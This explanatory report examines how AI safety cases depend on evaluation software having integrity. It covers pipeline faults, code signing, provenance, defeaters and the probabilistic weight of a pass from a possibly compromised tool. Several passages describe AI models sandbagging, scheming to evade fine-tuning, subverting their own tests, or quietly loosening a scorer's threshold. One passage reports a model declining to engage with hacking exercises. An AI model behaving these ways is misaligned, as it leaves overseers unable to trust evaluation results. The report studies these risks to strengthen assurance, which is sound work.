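# Integrity of evaluation software in AI safety assurance: code signing, build provenance and unverified tools as defeaters

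## What a test result for an AI system depends on

An AI evaluation is a test that gives tasks to an AI model, grades the replies and turns the grades into a score. Developers run evaluations before they release a model. So do government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems. An evaluation needs code to load the questions, send them to the model, run any code the model writes, grade the answers and record the outcome. This code is the *evaluation software*. The *toolchain* is the evaluation software together with the compilers, packages and build services that produce it. Evaluation software has *integrity* when the program that ran is the one people reviewed and intended to run, unaltered.

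Integrity matters most when a score supports a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case for an AI model might start with the claim that the model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack on its own, then divide it into narrower claims, each supported by test scores. A *defeater* is a specific reason to doubt any claim, evidence or inference in the case. One example is that nobody checked which version of the grading program ran. Safety engineers call this an undermining defeater because it removes a reason to think the model is safe without giving a reason to think it is dangerous.

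### One question, from data file to score

Take an invented multiple-choice question about computer security: a description of a software flaw, four possible causes, and C as the right answer. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, give a compact description of the route it travels. They audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) on ten models, and they write the score of a model *m* on a benchmark *b* as a nest of functions:

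$$S_b(m) = A_b(E_b(I_b(m, P_b(D_b))))$$

From the inside out, *D* is the dataset, *P* the prompt, *I* the inference step that gets the model's reply, *E* the extraction and scoring of an answer, and *A* the aggregation of many answers into one number. Each function works on the output of the one inside it, so an error at any stage carries into every later stage. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, an open-source framework for writing and running evaluations, has a component for most of these stages.

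The question starts as a row in a file, with its text in one column and the correct answer, C, in another. A *data loader* reads the row. If the loader paired each question with the answer from the row below, a model that knew every answer would score about as well as one that guessed. Real loading errors are harder to notice. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) audited a test of whether AI agents obey instructions that an attacker has hidden in emails and files. The software planted the hidden instruction only if a free-text field matched one of four fixed phrases. In 39 of 43 test attacks the field did not match, so the agent never encountered the attack, but the software still counted a trial each time.

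Next, a template wraps the question in instructions. In the audit by Berriche and colleagues, the template for one benchmark, CyberMetric, contained a literal placeholder showing where the answer should go. Two of the ten models returned mostly empty replies, one copied the placeholder back, and one continued writing the instructions. All four gave valid answers once the placeholder was removed.

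The wrapped question then goes to the *model client library*, the code that talks to the model, often over the internet. One wrong setting here can invalidate a run. The benchmark SecEval limited each reply to five tokens (a token is a word or part of one), but the service hosting OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rejected any request with a limit below 16, so every request failed. The scorer received error messages instead of answers, found the occasional matching letter in them, and gave the model 0.3%. With the limit at 16, the same model scored 81.4%. The software that serves the model can also change the score. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) points out that serving programs differ in how they format prompts, split text into tokens and set sampling, so the same model can score differently on the same question.

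Many safety tests ask the model to do something, such as break into a practice server. Unlike a multiple-choice question, such a task requires an *agent harness*, or scaffold, which Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines as the system that lets a model act as an agent by passing its commands to tools and the results back. The same guide defines the *evaluation harness* as the infrastructure that runs the test from end to end. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a case where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a set of programming tasks under one agent harness and 55.4% under another.

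The agent's commands run in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment that kept the model, harness and tasks the same and varied only the sandbox's limits on memory and processing power. The score was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the strictest one. Part of the increase came from fewer crashes. Above about three times the specified allowance, the extra resources also let agents use methods that needed more than the strictest limit allowed, which made the test easier.

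A *scorer* must then find the answer in the reply and compare it with the correct answer, C. On RedSage-Bench, Berriche and colleagues found that one model scored 0.3% when the scorer required an exact match and 80.0% on the same replies when only the beginning had to match. Aggregation can distort a result just as much. On another task, Google's Gemma-4 gave two readable answers out of 1,000, both correct. The benchmark's rule excluded unreadable answers from the denominator and gave a score of 100.0%, whereas counting all 1,000 gives 0.2%.

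Finally, a test result depends on the *log writer*, which records what happened. *Evaluation Scores Are Perishable Knowledge Claims* (2026) describes an evaluation harness whose client and server were written in different programming languages and interpreted results differently, so the log showed every failed script as a success. Even when the log is sound, the published score may not match it. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an audit of saved results on 174 tasks, found recorded scores that fell to zero when the benchmark's own grader ran again on the saved output.

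No one has reported tampering in any of these cases, so they don't show how often people alter evaluation software on purpose. They do show that one line, in any of half a dozen places, can move a score from one end of the scale to the other, and an attacker could make the same change deliberately.

### Faults that look like good news

Most of the breakages above lowered the score. For a developer who wants to advertise a capable model, a low score is bad news, and somebody goes looking for the cause. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results. According to Anthropic, one of its researchers then found, among other problems, a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After repairs and a switch to a less restrictive agent harness the score was 95%. (The two changes came together, and the leaderboard team's own account, *CORE-Bench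 is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, puts the new harness first, so the grader cannot take the blame for all 53 points.)

When a safety argument claims that a model *lacks* a dangerous ability, a low score supports the claim, so there is no incentive to check whether a fault caused it. A dead network connection, a missing tool in the sandbox or an over-strict scorer can each produce a low score. On multiple-choice questions, a result like 0.3% should alarm any reader because it is far below what guessing would achieve. Hacking tasks have no guessing floor, so a score of zero could come from either a harmless model or a broken test.

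The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 attempts by nine models at 71 hacking exercises. In at least 30% of its attempts, one model failed to engage with the task and mostly repeated that it could not comply. The software was working, but the pass rate alone would have counted these attempts as ordinary failures. The institute concluded that it could not say whether the model was able to solve tasks it had never tried. Its companion piece, *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, warns that bugs may also make a model look less capable than it is when it is judged by pass rates alone.

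One partial remedy is to run the scorer on a solution known to be correct. Anthropic recommends giving each task a reference solution that passes every grader, and treating a 0% pass rate over many trials as more likely a sign of a broken task than of an incapable agent. A passing reference solution proves that the scorer can return a pass, but not that the model's own replies reached the scorer intact.

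Whether it is more dangerous for a test to overstate or understate a success rate depends on the safety claim. If the claim is that a filter stops attacks, a log that records the filter's failures as successes makes it look safer than it is. A test can also have faults that bias the result in opposite directions. In the test that Shaw audited, the agent could not obey hostile instructions in attacks that were never delivered, which lowered the attack success rate. A separate scoring fault raised it by counting an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, even for the user's legitimate purpose. On one set of recorded runs, that scoring rule gave an attack success rate of 21.7%, while checking what the agent actually did with the tool gave 1.2%. An evaluator who knows only that a tool is faulty therefore can't tell whether its result is too high or too low.

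### Integrity is not validity

A test has *validity* when it measures what it is meant to measure. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has ten governmental members, advises evaluators to define the ability they want to measure and justify why the chosen tasks measure it. This is separate from checking that the right program ran, and succeeding at either one does not help with the other.

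An evaluation tool can measure the wrong thing even if nobody has altered it. Anthropic recounts that METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, found several tasks with this problem in its own benchmark. The instructions told the agent to reach a stated score, but the grader passed only agents that exceeded it. Models that followed the instructions therefore scored lower than models that ignored them. Nobody had altered the grader, so it would have passed an integrity check even though its results were wrong.

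In the reverse case, the SecEval run starts out repaired, with a limit of 16 tokens and a score of 81.4%. If somebody with access to the machine changes the limit back to 5 the night before a safety test, the score drops to 0.3%. The questions and the reviewed code are unchanged, but the machine no longer runs the reviewed code.

The five-token limit was in SecEval's original pipeline, though, so it was a design error rather than a breach of integrity. The same line would be a breach if someone had added it to an approved version. Software has integrity when it matches a version that people examined and approved, so if nobody examined one, integrity can't be checked.

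### How the wrong software comes to run

An outside attacker can change a package that the evaluation software downloads, or the service that builds it. Evaluation software has many such points of attack. A user of *Inspect*, for example, installs the framework from a public package index, then a separate package for most of the companies whose models they will test. Each of these packages depends on others.

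An insider may want a particular result. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said the results for Llama 4, released in April 2025, "were fudged a little bit". By his account, the team used different models for different benchmarks and did not change the test software. The same motive could lead an insider to change a scorer, and an insider may have legitimate access to everything needed to do so.

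The AI system under test may also be able to change the code that grades it if it can run commands during the test.

Honest mistakes can also change a test result. A machine may keep last month's copy of the scorer, or a script's defaults may differ from the published method. CyberMetric's paper specified random sampling of the model's words, but the released script in effect always chose the most likely word. Berriche and colleagues found that, for one model, this difference changed whether the answer was right on 274 of 500 questions and moved the score by 40 points. Such mistakes are easy to make when a project changes quickly. The harness in *Evaluation Scores Are Perishable Knowledge Claims* went through 13 revisions of its output format in five weeks. Without version labels, an analysis script will compare scores from incompatible versions and raise no error.

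### Digests, signatures and the records built on them

The simplest standard tool software engineers have for checking that a program is the intended one is the *digest*, a short fixed-length value that a cryptographic hash function computes from a file. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits for a file of any size, usually written as 64 characters. If someone changes the token limit from 16 to 5, roughly half of those bits change. An evaluator can record the digest on the day of the review and compare it with the digest on the day of the run. A match shows, for practical purposes, that the two files are identical. It does not show that the recorded digest came from a good file, because anyone who can replace a download can often replace the digest printed beside it.

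A *public-key signature* links a file's digest to whoever holds a particular key. The publisher generates two linked numbers, a secret private key and a public key to share, and uses the private key and the digest to make the signature. Anyone with the file, the signature and the public key can then check the signature, and in practice nobody can make one that passes without the private key. *Code signing* is the use of such signatures on software. A valid signature shows that whoever controlled the key signed those exact bytes. It does not show that the signer read the code, that the code works, or that the key wasn't stolen. An outdated release also passes the check, because its signature is still valid. *Pinning*, which means naming the exact version or digest to install, prevents an outdated release from being accepted in place of the intended one. Both checks protect a machine only if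 it performs them and blocks software that fails.

A public key is a number, so the person checking a signature needs to know whose key it is. A *certificate* is a signed statement, usually from an organisation called a certificate authority, that a given public key belongs to a given name. The person checking then has to trust the authority, which can make mistakes, and the certificate is not an assessment of the software.

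Reviewers read source code, but a build step turns that code into the packaged program that runs. *Provenance* is a record of where, how and from which source an artifact (any file a build produces) was built. Because a record can be false, build systems often issue it as an *attestation*, a signed, machine-readable statement about an artifact or a computation. A valid attestation proves that the holder of a particular key made the statement about the file with a particular digest. Whether the statement is true depends on how well the signer could observe the build and whether an attacker controlled the signer. Provenance formats and levels differ in how much they require on these two points.

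All of this concerns the software, but a safety case cites a score. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) raises this problem with two widely used systems: in-toto, which records signed attestations for the steps of a build, and Sigstore, which gives open-source projects free signing. Both bind a released program to the process that built it, but they don't bind a published number to a run of that program, and a table of invented results can look just like a real one. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to record the model version, the provider and the exact code version with every log. These records are enough to expose an honest mix-up, but anyone able to edit the log can change the version.

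## An AI cyber safety case and the doubt about its test software

The United Kingdom formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and engineers maintain a case from the start of a system's development until its retirement. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to hacking. They set out how a developer could argue that a model is too weak at cyberattacks to pose an unacceptable risk. They call this an inability argument because it claims that the system could not do the harm even with every safeguard removed. The template describes no real model, and a developer would have to fill in the tests and results, but it shows exactly where a test score enters a safety argument and how much the argument depends on it.

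### From an acceptable risk to one score

The template uses a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence. A claim is a statement, such as one about what a model can do. An argument connects a claim to narrower claims beneath it, and the lowest claims rest on evidence. Some arguments split a claim into parts (decomposition). Others replace a claim that cannot be tested directly with a similar, testable one (substitution). Each step also needs a side-claim, for instance that the parts cover the whole claim or that the substitute is close enough to the original.

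One branch of the template runs as follows, with its original labels:

| Claim | Step to the next claim down |
|---|---|
| C1.1: Deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk | Split attacks into conventional and novel ones |
| C2.1: The system would not help attackers carry out conventional attacks | Split by attacker, method and target |
| C3.1: It would not raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice in attacking critical national infrastructure | Swap real attacks for practice exercises |
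| C4.1: It would not do so on a set of exercises in finding software flaws | Choose ways of running the exercises |
| C6.1: It would not do so when the model works automatically under human oversight | Swap the ability for a score |
| C7.1: In that test, the model did not score above the apprentice baseline | Evidence E7.1: the result, and a second review of it |

The exercises are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must find a random string (the flag) hidden in a practice system. Goemans and colleagues point out that a program can grade them quickly, because the model either has the flag or does not. A short piece of code therefore determines, for each exercise, whether the bottom claim holds. Suppose that the set contains 40 exercises, that apprentices solve 12 of them, and that the log records 3 as solved by the model.

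Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined how much confidence this argument deserves. Some of its claims require a forecast, such as whether executives would take a dangerous system offline. In their view, C7.1 needs no forecast because it follows deductively from the evaluation result, so its probability given the evidence "can simply be set to 1".

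That is correct if "score" means the number in the log, since 3 is less than 12, but then C7.1 is a claim about a log file. The claims above it are about what the model can do, so there "score" has to mean the number of exercises the model solved under the agreed grading rules. The log supports that only if the agreed grader produced it. Elsewhere in the paper, Barrett and colleagues warn against equivocation, where a key term changes meaning between levels of a safety case, and "score" may be an example.

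The template's best protection against a bad log is the second half of E7.1, where Goemans and colleagues suggest independent reviews or secondary analyses to rule out material errors in how the evaluators ran the test or interpreted the outcome. They also want an independent reviewer to see the transcripts of individual runs. A reviewer who reads the transcripts may notice that the model printed a correct flag and got no credit for it, but one who only recalculates the total from the saved grades will get 3 again, whatever program assigned those grades.

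### Rebutting, undercutting and undermining

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished rebutting defeaters from undercutting ones. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence does not support the conclusion, which may still be true. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, at Carnegie Mellon University, later used defeaters in a method called eliminative argumentation, in which confidence in a claim grows as people find and eliminate reasons to doubt it. Their method also includes undermining defeaters, which challenge the evidence itself. Barrett and colleagues use all three types.

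The invented result of 3 out of 40 could meet any of them. If another laboratory tests the same model and it solves 20 exercises, that rebuts C7.1. If the model was sandbagging, meaning that it deliberately did worse than it could, the log is an accurate record of the test but a poor guide to the model's ability, which undercuts the argument. If nobody can establish which grading program produced the 3, the record itself is in question, and that undermines it. Exercises that measure the wrong skill belong with sandbagging, so a failure of validity usually undercuts, whereas a failure of integrity undermines. (The border depends partly on wording. If the evidence is only "a log file containing the number 3", nobody doubts that the file exists, and the doubt moves to the inference from file to score. Goemans and colleagues call E7.1 an evaluation result, which puts the doubt in the evidence.)

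Plenty of legitimate research code is unsigned, so a missing signature alone doesn't justify inferring tampering. It does remove one reason to believe that the reviewed grader produced the 3. This matters little if the evaluators have another reason, such as matching digests from the review and the run. Otherwise, they are assuming that somebody installed the right program.

A signature that fails the check is a worse sign than a missing one, because either the file has changed since the publisher signed it or somebody used the wrong key. Even a failed check would undermine the result without rebutting the claim, since an altered grader can raise or lower a score.

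### What an open doubt does to the top claim

Barrett and colleagues use *Assurance 2.0*, a method developed by the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. A developer builds the argument, people search it for defeaters, and somebody then judges the doubts that remain. Until somebody resolves a defeater, the claim it affects counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it, including the top one.

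If evidence refutes the defeater, the developer needs to do nothing more about it. If the defeater is right, the developer can mitigate it by changing the system or the argument so that it no longer applies. Otherwise, the developer can assess the risk and accept what is left as residual doubt. Barrett and colleagues define residual doubts as minor, and the case fails if a significant doubt remains that nobody can remove.

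The method also separates exact defeaters, which make a claim false if they hold, from exploratory ones, which only leave it unsupported. Doubt about a grader's identity is exploratory, so it leaves C7.1 and each claim above it in the table, up to C1.1, unsupported. The model may well be harmless, but the developer can't cite this argument as a reason to think so.

One grader is usually used for many tests. If the developer uses the same grader for finding flaws and for exploiting them, and for every way of running the exercises, a doubt about that grader applies to every score in the case. Barrett and colleagues report that Bloomfield and Rushby's category of "evidential doubt" covers something close to this. It includes minor systematic concerns that affect several pieces of evidence at once, so somebody has to manage the cumulative risk.

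### What the published lists leave out

Goemans and colleagues name eight defeaters to their own template. None of them questions the software that produced the scores, and none applies to C7.1. Barrett and colleagues put the eight in a table and estimated how likely each was to hold, using 50 simulated experts that ran on a small OpenAI model. Two concern events after release, when attacks may outpace monitoring and developers have an incentive not to shut a system down. Another is that serious attacks may stay secret, so nobody plans for them. Two concern the exercises. Evaluators under commercial pressure may pick tasks the model does badly on, and combined scores may miss real abilities. The other three concern whether the evaluators got the model's best performance. They may not know of every enhancement that others use, attackers may have better training data, and the model may scheme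 to evade the fine-tuning meant to bring out its abilities. The estimated likelihood was 19% for scheming and between 62% and 73% for the others.

Barrett and colleagues also offer a checklist of further doubts, grouped under faulty reasoning, uncertainty about the future, completeness and cognitive bias. No item covers which program ran. The closest is about whether developers have critically assessed the reliability of their evaluation methods, but it is meant to guard against overconfidence, and its example is a method that fails to bring out a model's full ability. A scoring rule appears only in an example about underestimating how long it takes to validate one.

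Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) went further in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, spending about four person-months looking for weaknesses in an actual safety case. Google DeepMind had published the case to argue that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. The reviewers' list of twenty numbered defeaters, some of which DeepMind had already noted, covers definitions, thresholds, human oversight, the choice of tests and sandbagging, but it too omits the scoring software.

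The reviewers leave this doubt out of their numbered list but raise it in their separate counter-arguments. They object that DeepMind's case does not treat the evaluation pipeline as a possible target for attackers. They add that, unless somebody independently verifies the evaluation infrastructure, a result may reflect flaws in the testing apparatus, or the model may have subverted its own test. They ask developers to disclose model versions and configuration details, but do not discuss signatures or provenance.

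The reviewers also describe how a scorer could go wrong without anyone replacing it. A misaligned model that writes code for its developer could slightly loosen a threshold in a safety benchmark's scoring logic. People checking the change might approve it because it is small and they trust AI-written code. The reviewers rate the plausibility of this route as low to moderate, and rising. Comparing the program that runs with the one people approved would not reveal the problem, because the two are the same.

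### A class for the doubt

Safety teams are more likely to look for a doubt if it has a place in a standard list. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) collects defeaters from six safety arguments in ten papers and sorts them into seven classes: logical fallacies, contextual, evidence validity, requirements, structural, adversarial and uncertainty. Doubt about a grader fits under evidence validity, which covers anything that makes data, test results or observations less trustworthy.

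The most similar example in the taxonomy paper concerns a small drone. The claim is that the battery has enough charge to complete the flight, and the defeater is "Unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated." The monitor may be accurate, but if nobody has calibrated it, a reading of 80% is a poor reason to take off. The same applies to releasing a model because it scored 3 on a grader that nobody has identified.

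Gohar and colleagues use the uncalibrated monitor as an introductory example and do not assign it a class, but they file a similar case, a misconfigured monitor, under contextual defeaters. That makes sense for a drone, because the monitor flies with it and is part of the system being assessed. A grader exists only to produce evidence about the model, so the evidence validity class suits it better. If somebody had swapped the grader on purpose, the adversarial class would also fit, and Gohar and colleagues accept that their classes overlap.

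### The doubt written out as a card

A one-line defeater is hard to investigate. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) complain that several defeaters in the literature amount to "Unless it doesn't work." They reviewed 46 papers and designed a standard form that covers what the doubt is, why it matters, who raised it, when and where it arises, and how to deal with it. One of their completed cards, about a drone's system for avoiding other aircraft, includes a proposed fix, a note that the fix is not available on all airframes, and the risk that would remain.

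The following card uses their fields but is an invented example, written for the result of 3 out of 40.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Metadata | ID: CYB-07. Tag: scorer identity. Type: evidence validity. Version: 1.0. Date: 1 December 2026. Status: open |
| What: affected node | C7.1, through its evidence E7.1 |
| What: description | Unless the scoring program that ran was not the one reviewed |
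| What: source | An external reviewer compared the code-review notes with the run log |
| Why: rationale | Reviewers read the source code of version 1.4 on 2 November. The test machine downloaded a package labelled 1.4 on 9 November and ran the test that day. The package came without a signature, and nobody recorded a digest on either date |
| Why: underlying assumption | The label "1.4" always refers to the same code |
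| Why: severity | High. Ten wrongly rejected flags would put the model at 13, above the baseline of 12. The same scorer graded every other test in the case |
| Who | A test engineer and a software security specialist. No automated search |
| When | Trigger: any new installation or release of the scorer. Frequency: every run. Phase: testing before deployment |
| Where | The scorer package on the test machine, in automated runs with human oversight |
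| How: monitoring and mitigation | Record a digest at the review and compare it at the start of each run. Rescore the saved transcripts with a separately written program |
| How: reliability and validity | The comparison works if an attacker controls neither the recorded digest nor the test machine |
| How: limitations | A digest taken now identifies the package on the machine today, which may differ from the one that ran on 9 November |
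| How: residual risks | Faulty build tools. An error that both scorers share |
| Notes | Nobody alleges tampering |

The card makes a vague worry specific enough to check against evidence. It also shows that the description contains several separate doubts. Somebody may have replaced the package between the publisher and the test machine. The package may not match the source code that the reviewers read. The machine may have run something else. None of these problems would matter if every plausible version of the scorer gave the same grades.

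### Four replies to the card

If the publisher supplies a valid signature for the package, that removes the doubt about whether the package was replaced on its way to the test machine, as long as the publisher's key was safe. It does not show that this is the package the reviewers approved, because a publisher signs every release, including ones the reviewers never saw. The reviewers could have provided that evidence by signing the digest of the package they approved.

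Rebuilding the reviewed source answers the doubt about the source code if the result is byte-for-byte identical to the package on the test machine. If the build tools are sound, the reviewers' findings then apply to that package. The match also makes the publisher's signature largely unnecessary for this purpose, because it no longer matters who delivered the file.

Neither reply shows what the machine ran on 9 November. Someone could have installed the correct package afterwards. A setting outside the package could also have changed the outcome, as the limit on reply length did in SecEval.

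Another reply is to rerun the grading on independent software. If a scorer written by different people also finds three flags in the 40 saved transcripts, it hardly matters which program graded them the first time. In Assurance 2.0 terms, the new evidence mitigates the defeater but leaves the original question open. Of the four replies, only this one could expose a loosened threshold that human reviewers had approved.

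How much the second scorer adds depends on how different it is from the first. Barrett and colleagues explain that a second piece of evidence adds most when it would be expected if the claim were true, but the first piece alone gives little reason to expect it. A scorer that copies the first one's answer-finding code would probably repeat its mistakes, so its agreement adds little. Rescoring also relies on the transcripts being accurate. If the client library cut the model's replies short, both scorers would grade the same incomplete replies. Repeating the whole test on separate software would also check for this problem, but would take much more resources. The model might then solve a different number of exercises by chance, so the evaluators would have to decide in advance how large a difference counts as disagreement.

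A developer who accepts the defeater as residual doubt states that the wrong scorer may have run and that the risk is tolerable, which leaves the doubt as large as before. In the DeepMind review, Barrett and colleagues require that somebody has assessed, communicated and accepted such a risk, and they criticise DeepMind for neither quantifying its remaining risks nor explaining why they are acceptable. The invented case could not currently meet that standard, because ten misgraded exercises would reverse the result. After a matching rebuild and an independent rescoring, the risk would be much smaller, because it would require both that the wrong program ran and that a separate scorer made the same errors. A developer could reasonably accept that risk, at least until the next release of the scorer reopens the card.

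### Whether the list of doubts ever ends

A critic could object that the checking never ends, because the program that calculates digests might be faulty, and so might whatever checks that program. In the DeepMind review, Barrett and colleagues concede that evaluating the evaluators creates an infinite regress. Gohar and colleagues note that complete documentation takes a lot of time, and they warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team lists many low-impact doubts to look thorough and leaves out the serious ones.

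The usual reply is to rank the doubts. Barrett and colleagues would first deal with defeaters that threaten the logic of the argument, then with those that would force the widest changes to the system or the case. They give each of the others a score:

$$\text{priority} = \frac{W_P \times P + W_I \times I}{W_E \times E}$$

*P* is the estimated probability that the defeater holds, *I* is how much refuting it would raise confidence in the top claim, and *E* is the effort needed to settle it. All three are between 0 and 1. The *W*s are weights that the team sets beforehand. In the illustration, where every weight is 1, the doubt about whether monitoring would catch new kinds of attack in time scores 1.38, and the doubt about whether managers would follow the shutdown protocol under pressure scores 0.85.

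As an invented example, the card's defeater might have a probability of 0.05 and an impact of 0.04. If the evaluators recorded digests, they can resolve the doubt in minutes, so the effort might be 0.1 and the priority (0.05 + 0.04) / 0.1 = 0.9, between the two scores above. If they recorded nothing and have to rebuild the package and rescore every transcript, the effort might be 0.6, and the priority drops to 0.15. The defeater has the same probability and impact in both cases, but the team without digests would put it near the bottom of the list.

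The example also shows a weakness in the formula. An unlikely fault that would invalidate every score gets a low probability and also a low impact, because refuting an unlikely doubt adds little confidence. It moves up the list only if it is easy to check. Barrett and colleagues caution that the choice of weights strongly affects the order, and they recommend testing how much the order changes when the weights do.

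Ranking the doubts determines which to investigate first, but Assurance 2.0 still requires the developer to resolve every defeater or accept what remains of it. Bloomfield and Rushby's standard for a finished case limits the list, because it requires only that no credible doubts remain "that could change the decision". The doubt about an unidentified scorer is credible and could change the decision, because unintentional mismatches between the intended and the actual software do happen and can change a score substantially, as with CyberMetric. A faulty digest program is a much weaker candidate, because it would have to give the same value for two different files, and checking with a second digest program takes seconds.

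## How much an uncertain tool weakens a passed test

In Assurance 2.0, an open doubt of any size about the scorer leaves every claim above it unsupported. A developer deciding how much effort to spend resolving the doubt also needs to know how strong the test result still is as evidence. A short calculation gives an answer, which past a certain point depends almost entirely on the tool rather than the test.

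### What one pass is worth

Suppose that a system is either safe or unsafe, and that a tool tests it and reports a pass or a fail. A sound tool passes a safe system with probability *a* and an unsafe one with probability *b*. There is also a probability *q* that the tool is compromised, in which case it reports a pass whatever the system is like. A safe system can therefore pass in two ways. Either the tool is sound and passes it, with probability (1 − *q*)*a*, or the tool is compromised, with probability *q*. The same holds for an unsafe system, with *b* in place of *a*. Dividing one total by the other gives the *likelihood ratio*, the number of times more probable a pass is if the system is safe than if it is unsafe:

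$$L = \frac{(1-q)a + q}{(1-q)b + q}$$

A pass multiplies the odds that the system is safe by this ratio. Suppose *a* is 0.95, *b* is 0.05 and the evaluator starts at even odds. If the tool is certainly sound, *L* is 19, so a pass raises the odds to 19 to 1, or a 95% probability that the system is safe. If *q* is 0.01, *L* is about 16 and the probability is 94%. If *q* is 0.1, *L* is about 6.6 and the probability is 87%.

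"Compromised" here covers accidents as well as attacks, such as a dead network connection that gives every model a reassuringly low score. The always-pass assumption is pessimistic, because some faults do less damage. If a faulty tool failed every system, for example, a pass would prove that the tool didn't have that fault. But faults that make every system pass are the most serious kind for a safety argument.

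A better test can't fully make up for a doubtful tool. The numerator is at most 1 and the denominator is at least *q*, so *L* cannot exceed 1/*q*. A perfect test, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, reaches that limit, which is 100 when *q* is 0.01 and 10 when *q* is 0.1.

*Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) recommends weighing evidence with a *confirmation measure*, a formula for how strongly the evidence supports a claim. One such measure, which came out of Good and Turing's wartime codebreaking, is the logarithm of the ratio *L*. Another, by Kemeny and Oppenheim, divides the difference between the two pass probabilities by their sum. In the example, this second measure falls from 0.90 with a sound tool to 0.74 when *q* is 0.1, and it would be zero if the tool were certainly compromised. A high final probability doesn't show that the test added any support, because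 an evaluator who was 95% sure before the test will still be 95% sure after a pass from a worthless tool.

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) applies the Kemeny–Oppenheim measure to a hypothetical test oracle, which judges whether each test came out right. In the example, engineers had validated the oracle extensively, but against the previous version of the system, and the requirements had changed slightly since then. The old validation gave no evidence about the changed requirements, so Bloomfield and Rushby set the measure at zero. An evaluator who trusts a scorer because last year's release worked has the same problem if the scorer has changed since.

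### Running the test again

The usual response to a weak test is to repeat it. Suppose that the evaluator runs it *n* times and it passes every time. Assume that a sound tool's errors are independent from run to run, and that a compromised tool stays compromised throughout. Then

$$L_n = \frac{(1-q)a^n + q}{(1-q)b^n + q}$$

With a sound tool, three passes would give a ratio of 19 × 19 × 19 = 6,859. With *q* at 0.01, the ratio is only 85 after three passes. It drops to 82 after a fourth and to 8.6 after fifty, which is lower than after one. The ratio falls because a safe system should fail about one run in twenty, so a sound tool would rarely report fifty passes in a row, while a compromised tool would always report them, whether or not the system was safe.

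Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analysed this effect in several settings, one of which is a police identity parade. They took from an earlier experiment that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time, and estimated 13% for an innocent one. They then assumed that one parade in a hundred is so badly run that 90% of witnesses pick the suspect regardless. Starting from even odds, confidence in the suspect's guilt peaks after three unanimous witnesses and then declines, without ever reaching 95%. (They also give a statistical defence of a rule in the Talmud under which a defendant went free if every judge voted to convict.)

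The decline depends on *a* being less than 1. If a safe system always passes, the ratio rises towards 1/*q* and does not fall. Gunn and colleagues give an example from cryptography, the Rabin–Miller procedure for checking whether a number is prime. It always accepts a prime, and each round has at most a one-in-four chance of accepting a number that isn't. Sixty-four rounds should cut that chance to 2<sup>−128</sup>, a common target. But a cosmic ray might flip one bit of the program so that it accepts every number. For a program that has been in memory for a month, Gunn and colleagues put the probability of this at 2.6 × 10<sup>−13</sup>, which is more than 2<sup>80</sup> times the target. No number of rounds can bring the overall chance of error below that probability, and on these figures the rounds after about the twenty-first add almost nothing. Their remedy is to improve the tool by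 using memory that detects and corrects flipped bits.

### When unsafe systems are likelier to have altered tools

So far *q* has been the same for safe and unsafe systems. In practice it may differ. A developer whose model is safe has little reason to touch the scorer, and a model that is good at breaking into computers is better placed than a weak one to alter the code that grades it. Let *q<sub>S</sub>* be the probability of compromise given a safe system and *q<sub>U</sub>* the probability given an unsafe one:

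$$L = \frac{(1-q_S)a + q_S}{(1-q_U)b + q_U} \leq \frac{1}{q_U}$$

Suppose nobody alters the tool when the system is safe, but one unsafe system in five comes with an altered tool. At even odds the overall probability of compromise is still 0.1, but the ratio for a single pass drops from 6.6 to 4.0, and its limit drops from 10 to 5. Repeating the test also does more harm. With equal probabilities of compromise, a long run of passes could at worst return the evaluator to the starting odds. Here the ratio for the whole run falls below 1 at the thirty-second straight pass, so the run becomes evidence that the system is unsafe.

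A similar reversal appears in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007). The paper models an expert judging whether a safety system fails less than once in 1,000 demands, after tests that found no failures. In the model, an incorrect oracle always reports no failures. The specification may also be wrong, and in the relevant example a wrong specification makes both an incorrect oracle and a bad system more likely.

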